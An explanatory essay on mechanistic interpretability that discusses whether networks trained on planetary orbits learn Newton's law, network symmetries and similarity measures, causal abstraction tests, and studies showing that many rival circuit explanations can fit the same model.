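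They reasoned that a network which had learned Newtonian mechanics should find it easy to learn other quantities that depend on the same facts. First they made 100 small datasets, each based on a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities, and trained a separate copy of the network on each. The copies often made different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state, and similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

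They then trained the network to predict the force on each planet and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When Vafa and colleagues gave a very simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

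That comparison is slightly unfair to the network, because the simple predictor was told the masses. A light planet's orbit barely depends on its mass, so the network had almost no way to learn that mass from positions. Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem by including two known forces from each test orbit. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which visibly affect each other's motion, and the formula was still wrong. In another test they rescaled the forces so that mass hardly mattered, and the predictions for our own solar system were poor. The lack of information about the masses therefore doesn't explain the whole failure.

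A program could predict a planet's positions accurately without a force law by fitting an ellipse to the earlier positions and continuing along it, as Kepler might have done. Vafa and colleagues think their network used separate rules of thumb that don't carry over to new tasks. They found a similar pattern in networks trained on the board game Othello. When they trained these networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed board was often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. Training a network to predict the next move does little to make it distinguish between boards that allow the same moves.

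Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Kepler to Newton* that the fault lies in how Vafa and colleagues set up the network. The setup divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began with no information about which bins were adjacent. Even after training, its embeddings recorded positions only roughly (R² of about 0.86), and a network can't calculate distances well without accurate positions.

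Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors didn't build up. They varied how many past positions the transformers could use. To see what the models represented, they used linear probes, which fit a weighted sum of activations to a chosen quantity.

| Past positions available | Fit to the force (R²) | Fit to the ellipse's dimensions and direction (R²) |
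|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

They conclude that a network with a short memory becomes Newtonian and one with a long memory becomes Keplerian. The Keplerian networks predicted more accurately, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. If they are right, a researcher who selected networks for accuracy alone would tend to choose Keplerian ones, which don't contain the force law.

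The evidence for the Newtonian network is weaker than the figure of 0.999 suggests. Over a short interval Δt, a planet's position r obeys

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + (Δt)² × acceleration.

The acceleration is therefore approximately a weighted sum of the two positions the network receives and the one it predicts. If all three are available in the activations, a linear probe can find the acceleration regardless of how the network made its prediction. Liu and colleagues also used the same central mass for every orbit, so force and acceleration were interchangeable.

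A network can likewise contain one of Kepler's regularities without containing a force law. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports that in a model trained on simulated orbits, the internal frequencies varied as the size of the orbit to the power −1.4991. Kepler's third law gives −1.5.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that probes give only indirect evidence of what a network has learned. They have shown that the force can be decoded from the activations of their short-memory networks, but they haven't shown that the networks rely on it. A more direct test would be to change the activations that represent the force and see whether the predicted orbit bends by the amount expected from Newton's law.

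## Which changes inside a network count, and how explanations are tested

Some changes to a network's weights don't affect anything it computes, so some differences between two trained networks are only differences in labelling. Anyone comparing two networks, or a network with an algorithm, first has to decide which internal differences to ignore.

### Reordering and rescaling hidden units

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe a network that returns the larger of two positive numbers. Between its inputs and its output are three hidden units:

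y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

ReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with 0. The output is half the sum of the three units' values. If the inputs are 5 and 3, the units have the values 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5.

The output is a sum over the units, so their order doesn't matter. Swapping the first and third units, along with the weights into and out of them, leaves the network's output the same for every input. Three units have 6 possible orders, and 64 units have about 10⁸⁹.

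We could also double the weights leading into y₁ and halve the weight leading out of it. For inputs of 5 and 3, y₁ would then be 4 instead of 2, but it would still add 1 to the output. This works for any positive factor c, because ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z). It fails for negative factors, since ReLU turns a negative number into 0.

Other parts of a network allow other changes that leave its output the same. In a simple transformer, attention compares two lists of numbers by multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Applying any invertible linear map to one list doesn't change the result if a matching change to the other list cancels it.

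Reordering and rescaling are like measuring a table in inches instead of centimetres. An experimenter intervening on a rescaled unit only has to convert the size of the change. Adding 1 to y₁ in the original network raises the output by ½, and so does adding 2 in the rescaled one.

Two networks can also compute the same function without being related in this way. For positive inputs, the two-unit network ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) also outputs the larger of the two numbers. No reordering or rescaling turns three working units into two, and the networks respond differently when a unit is removed. With x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 3, removing ReLU(x₁ − x₂) lowers the output from 5 to 4 in the three-unit network and from 5 to 3 in the two-unit network.

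### Three measures of similarity

Researchers often compare networks by giving them the same inputs and measuring how similar their activations are. Each measure is unchanged by certain transformations, much as the properties studied in each of Klein's geometries are.

The simplest measure pairs each unit in one network with the unit in the other whose activations correlate with it best. It ignores the order of the units and the scale of each one. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) ignores rotations of the whole set of activations and any rescaling that applies equally to all of them. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sums of activations in each network that correlate best, so it ignores every invertible linear map.

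Suppose a layer has two units, and four inputs give the activations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) after we subtract each unit's average. The table compares this layer with three altered versions.

| Change to the activations | Best match between units | CKA | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two units | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotate by 45° | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Multiply the first unit by 10 | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |

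To calculate CKA, we put the two sets of activations in tables X and Y, with a row for each input:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the stretched layer, this is 1,616 / (5.66 × 400.02), or 0.71. The stretched unit dominates the distances between inputs in one layer but not in the other.

Unit matching and CKA disagree about both the rotation and the stretch, so neither is always stricter. In a ReLU layer, multiplying one unit by 10 is a harmless rescaling, and the CKA of 0.71 exaggerates the difference. A rotation is usually not harmless, because ReLU acts on each unit separately, so two layers can have a CKA of 1 and still have a real difference. The network's structure is therefore a better guide to choosing a measure than the measure's popularity.

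A measure that ignores too many differences will rate almost any two networks as similar. With only three inputs, CCA would give a perfect score to almost any pair of two-unit layers. The correlations between Schiffman's cores were less impressive than they looked for the same reason. Using many more inputs than units reduces this problem, but a high score still shows only that similar information is present in both networks, not that either uses it.

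### Swapping values between inputs

Causal abstraction is a way of testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a task about two pairs of shapes, where each shape is a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm first works out whether the first pair matches (call this P), then whether the second pair matches (Q), and finally whether P and Q are the same. The test has four steps:

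1. Assign each variable of the algorithm to a part of the network. In their example, four hidden units stand for P and four others for Q.
2. Choose a base input, such as pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. P is true and Q is false, so the answer is "false". Then choose a source input, such as square, pentagon, triangle, triangle, for which Q is true.
3. Run the network on the base input, but replace the activations of the four Q units with the ones they have for the source input. Make the same replacement in the algorithm. P and Q are now both true, so the algorithm's answer changes to "true".
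4. Check whether the network's answer agrees, and repeat with other inputs. The proportion of agreements is the interchange intervention accuracy.

There are 81 possible inputs, which gives 6,561 combinations for swapping P alone, another 6,561 for swapping Q alone, and 531,441 for swapping both from separate sources. Geiger and colleagues chose the weights of their network by hand so that it would pass every test.

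The swaps can show that an algorithm reaches the network's answers by different steps. Geiger and colleagues simplify their three-unit network to an algorithm that checks which number is larger and returns that number. The two agree on all ordinary inputs. Now suppose the inputs are 5 and 3, but we replace y₁ and y₂ with their values for 1 and 4, which are 0 and 3. In the algorithm, this swap changes the result of the check to "the second number is larger", so it returns 3. The network returns ½(0 + 3 + 8) = 5.5, which is neither of the inputs. An algorithm that adds the sum of the numbers to the difference between them and halves the result also gives 5.5 after the swap, so it describes the network's steps better.

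Trained networks rarely store a variable in its own set of units. Researchers therefore use a method called distributed alignment search, which looks for a rotation of the activations after which the swaps work. They count an algorithm as present if it appears after some rotation, so they have again chosen which transformations to permit.

### Circuits and algorithms that all pass

A perfect score is evidence for an algorithm only over rivals that would score worse. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rivals in networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another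 is to check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true. They listed 56 such formulas.

They tried both strategies that researchers use on larger networks. One begins with a circuit, a subset of the units and connections that can do the task. They ran every possible subset by itself, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its activations. The circuits had 45,543 interpretations in all, an average of 535.8 each.

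The other strategy starts with an algorithm and uses swaps to look for it in the network. A search for only two algorithms found 159 mappings with perfect scores, including some for each algorithm.

The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

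These totals depend on what counts as a separate explanation. If a circuit still works after gaining an unnecessary connection, it counts twice, once with the connection and once without. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm found in two places as two incompatible explanations, although someone who only wants to know the algorithm would count them as one. Running a circuit by itself shows that it could do the task, but not that the full network relies on it.

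The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss, because they passed swap tests in the complete network and represent two different algorithms. XOR may be unusually easy for many explanations to fit, though, because it has only four input combinations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell as they added gates, up to about four. More demanding behaviour therefore seems to rule out some explanations, but more than one still remained.

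### Maps powerful enough to fit anything

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations and similar linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map between network and algorithm can be as complicated as we like. They proved that every algorithm for a task then maps perfectly onto every network that performs the task, under four further conditions:

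- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all the inputs apart.
- Every layer has some pattern of activations that leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

Roughly, the proof works because an unlimited map can act as a codebook. Each input produces its own pattern of activations, so the map can pair that pattern with the value the algorithm's variable would have for that input. After a swap, the map can select a pattern that makes the rest of the network give the required answer, regardless of how the network normally reaches its answers.

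A proof that such maps exist doesn't mean that a computer can find them, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. They compared maps that used individual units, linear maps such as rotations, and maps that were themselves neural networks. On a version of the matching-pairs task, the linear maps did worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network stored P and Q. This pattern disappeared with the neural-network maps, which were almost perfectly accurate in every layer. These maps also exceeded 80% accuracy on networks with random weights.

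The results for language models were more extreme. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the first or second name begins the second clause. Using neural-network maps, Sutter and colleagues got perfect scores on untrained models of every size they tried, even though these models had random weights and couldn't do the task. After full training, the two smallest models still couldn't do it, and their scores were lower than before.

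If untrained models also score 100%, a trained model's score of 100% is no evidence that it has learned the algorithm. The score seems to come from the map rather than the model.

This is a strong reason to restrict the map. A linear map is a natural choice because a layer normally begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, so the next layer could directly use a variable that a linear map can isolate. In the largest model, the linear maps' accuracy also rose during training at about the same time as the model's own performance.

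But some networks store information in other ways. Geiger and colleagues mention simple networks with "onion" representations, which a linear map cannot separate. They would rather treat each way of dividing up a network as a hypothesis that experiments could refute than build linearity into the theory. Sutter and colleagues have shown that no such experiment could refute such a hypothesis if the map is unlimited. They find no principled way to balance a map's simplicity against its accuracy, and recommend deciding case by case. They also admit that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even linear maps may add something the model lacks.

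A researcher can guard against this by choosing the kind of map before seeing the results, running the same test on an untrained network, and scoring the map on inputs that weren't used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues found a map using one set of names and tested it on different names, its accuracy was low. A map that had captured how the model keeps track of names in general should have done better.

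### Seven choices in finding a circuit

Nobody can search every circuit in a language model, so researchers use shortcuts, which involve choices of their own. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked how much those choices affect the result. European law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how their systems work, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts who examined the same model with the same software would file the same account.

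The model was GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 connections between its components in this analysis, and the task was again to complete sentences with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices:

- how to score the importance of a connection
- what to put in place of a removed activation
- which altered sentences to take the replacement from
- how to measure a circuit's performance
- what threshold the circuit had to meet
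- how to word the prompts
- which random sample of prompts to use

Every option came from published software. One scoring method crashed every time, leaving 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold.

A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers. The most common statement, a large circuit in the early layers, made up 41% of the total, and the next, a small circuit in the late layers, made up 28%. Two analyses chosen at random gave different statements 73% of the time. The choice of performance measure had the most influence, but analyses that used the same measure still gave different statements 59% of the time.

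Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 connections to 10,000. When Mahale left size out of the statement and compared only circuits of the same size, disagreement fell to 27%. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed 38% of the time, so the method does better than chance, but by less than one would hope.

The circuits overlapped very little, with the median pair sharing 4% of their connections. This need not matter if the circuits are interchangeable, like the same algorithm with its units in a different order, so Mahale checked whether they were right and wrong about the same sentences. They agreed on 60% of them, barely more than expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.015.

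Mahale's circuits are therefore not interchangeable. Méloux and colleagues found a different problem, since their circuits all reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. If Mahale's circuits make mistakes on different sentences, they cannot all be faithful accounts of one model, and many must be poor approximations. About a third of Mahale's circuits contained only 10 connections. Among the most accurate circuits, at around 95%, agreement reached 92%, but kappa is hard to interpret with so few mistakes to compare.

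Mahale's results are good evidence that a published circuit can depend heavily on the analyst's settings, but weaker evidence that the model has many equally good explanations. They also come from only one model and one task.

### Fixing the symmetries or looking for them

Two proposals from 2026 give invariance opposite places in the study of networks. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, take Klein's programme as their inspiration and put invariance at the start. They propose that a model is interpretable to a particular person if it has four symmetries:

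- Inference equivariance. Suppose we translate an input into the person's terms and let her predict the answer. The result should be the same as if we ran the model and translated its answer.
- Information invariance. The model can replace the input with something much smaller without losing any information that bears on the answer.
- Concept-closure invariance. Translating a word doesn't change which objects it applies to. "Black" may become "noir" but not "un".
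- Structural invariance. The model belongs to a class that the person can reason about.

XOR shows why the last condition depends on the person. A student who can reason only about weighted sums can't predict XOR, because no weighted sum is high when exactly one input is 1 and low otherwise. A researcher who also understands sums that include a max term can use x₁ + x₂ − 2 max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which equals 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. The same model would then be interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

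These conditions help decide whether, for example, a doctor can work with a model that predicts a patient's risk. Barbiero and colleagues accept that predicting a model's answers isn't enough, so they add structural invariance. But the structural properties they mention, such as being linear or always rising with the input, describe the function a model computes rather than how it computes it. Someone who understood modular addition could predict the answers of a Clock or a Pizza equally well without knowing which of the two she had.

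In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first ask how a network produces its behaviour and leave invariants until last. They treat the choice of explanatory object, which might be a single unit, a circuit or a pattern across thousands of units, as a hypothesis. Finding something interesting at one level doesn't show that it is the right level. They would then ask whether the network uses the information that researchers can decode from the object, what the object does with that information, and how the different parts depend on one another. Finally, they would look for what stays the same in other networks, and the answer may lead them to choose a different object.

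Finding that a part affects behaviour isn't enough to show that it produces the behaviour. If researchers briefly silence a certain region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing suffers at once, but if they destroy the region, the bird recovers its song. The sudden loss of its signals disturbs other regions that normally receive them, so the damage to the singing doesn't show that the silenced region itself produces the song. Removing part of a language model can mislead researchers in a similar way, because later parts partly compensate for the loss.

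Another experiment shows how to investigate how parts depend on one another. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, the front of its brain shows preparatory activity on both sides. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the normal pattern, but when they silenced both sides, it did not. Each side can apparently keep the plan going and restore it in the other, which the researchers could not have learned by silencing only one side.

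Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, similarly criticize research that stops once it has located a part. Other researchers had found layers that seemed to hold facts in a language model, but changing those layers did not reliably edit the facts. Vilas and colleagues recommend working on Marr's levels together, so that researchers can use a hypothesis about the algorithm to decide what to look for in the network, and use what the network can do to narrow down the plausible algorithms.

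The order that Hu and colleagues propose seems better for finding a mechanism, because a researcher who starts with the symmetries that suit a particular user may never notice the differences those symmetries ignore. But researchers can't leave every invariant until the end, since every similarity measure and alignment map already ignores some changes. Hu and colleagues allow for this with a separate principle that all such conclusions depend on how one measures. A researcher could reasonably begin by ignoring only changes that provably make no difference, such as reordering units, and treat every further invariance as something to discover.

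### Inputs that a network treats as equal

Researchers who compare a network's invariances with a person's usually choose the transformations themselves, such as rotating a picture. With model metamers, the transformations come from the network instead. The name comes from the study of colour, where metamers are physically different mixtures of light that look the same.

To make a model metamer, a researcher gives a network a picture of a dog and records the activations in one layer. A computer then adjusts a second picture, which starts as random noise, until it produces almost the same activations there. Everything after that layer depends only on those activations, so the network gives both pictures the same label. In the three-unit network that returns the larger number, the inputs 5 and 3 are a metamer of 5 and 1 at the output, because both pairs give 5. They aren't metamers at the hidden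 layer, where the units have the values 2, 0 and 8 for the first pair and 4, 0 and 6 for the second.

Jenelle Feather, Josh McDermott and colleagues reported in 2023 that people often could not recognise metamers made from the later layers of networks for vision and hearing. A picture that a network classified as a dog could look like noise to a person. Other networks often failed to recognise these metamers too, so networks with similar accuracy on ordinary pictures had different invariances.

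If people's answers depended only on a stage of vision that had all the invariances of the network's late layer, they would give the metamer the same label as the original. They don't, so the layer is not a correct model of any stage that alone determines their answers, however well it predicts their answers to ordinary photographs. The test is powerful because it uses changes that the network ignores, very few of which would turn up in a collection of photographs.

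If people recognised every metamer, that would prove much less. The network might still reach its answers differently from people, just as a Clock and a Pizza reach the same answers in different ways. It might also ignore fewer changes than people do, since the test reveals only changes that the network ignores. To find changes that people ignore but the network doesn't, a researcher would have to start with pictures that look alike to people and check whether the network treats them as equal.

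### Whether prediction and control are enough

Many explanations can pass the same tests, so one response is to stop looking for a unique one. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view in which an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and change what a network does. Physicists do something similar with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. They use whichever is more convenient.

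The issue came up in a dispute about distributed alignment search. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that swapping values can activate a dormant pathway, a part of the network that doesn't influence its normal behaviour. The output then changes as the algorithm predicts, but for a reason unrelated to how the network usually works. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the method still lets people predict and manipulate the network. Méloux and colleagues think that stating the purpose of the explanation resolves the disagreement.

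An engineer who only wants a model to use plural verbs can change whatever produces them, even if the change acts through a dormant pathway. Such a change is less useful for explaining how the model chooses verbs when nobody interferes, because the explanation would identify the wrong part of the network.

People who hold the pragmatic view also have to specify which predictions matter. Sutter and colleagues' map predicted the effects of swaps perfectly for familiar names but poorly for new ones. Similarly, the two-unit and three-unit networks give the same answers until one of them loses a unit. People often want explanations of networks so that they can predict behaviour in untested situations, which is where rival explanations are most likely to disagree.

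Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough to choose between rival explanations, since rejecting a completely different algorithm because it needs one more unit seems arbitrary. They suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's states and any omission to be justified. These tests would rule out some rivals, though perhaps not all.

If two explanations agreed about every input and every possible intervention, there would be little left to argue about, and the difference between them would be like a change in the order of the units. Two explanations that have passed only a limited set of tests may still disagree about an untested intervention, and a researcher can look for such an intervention and try it.
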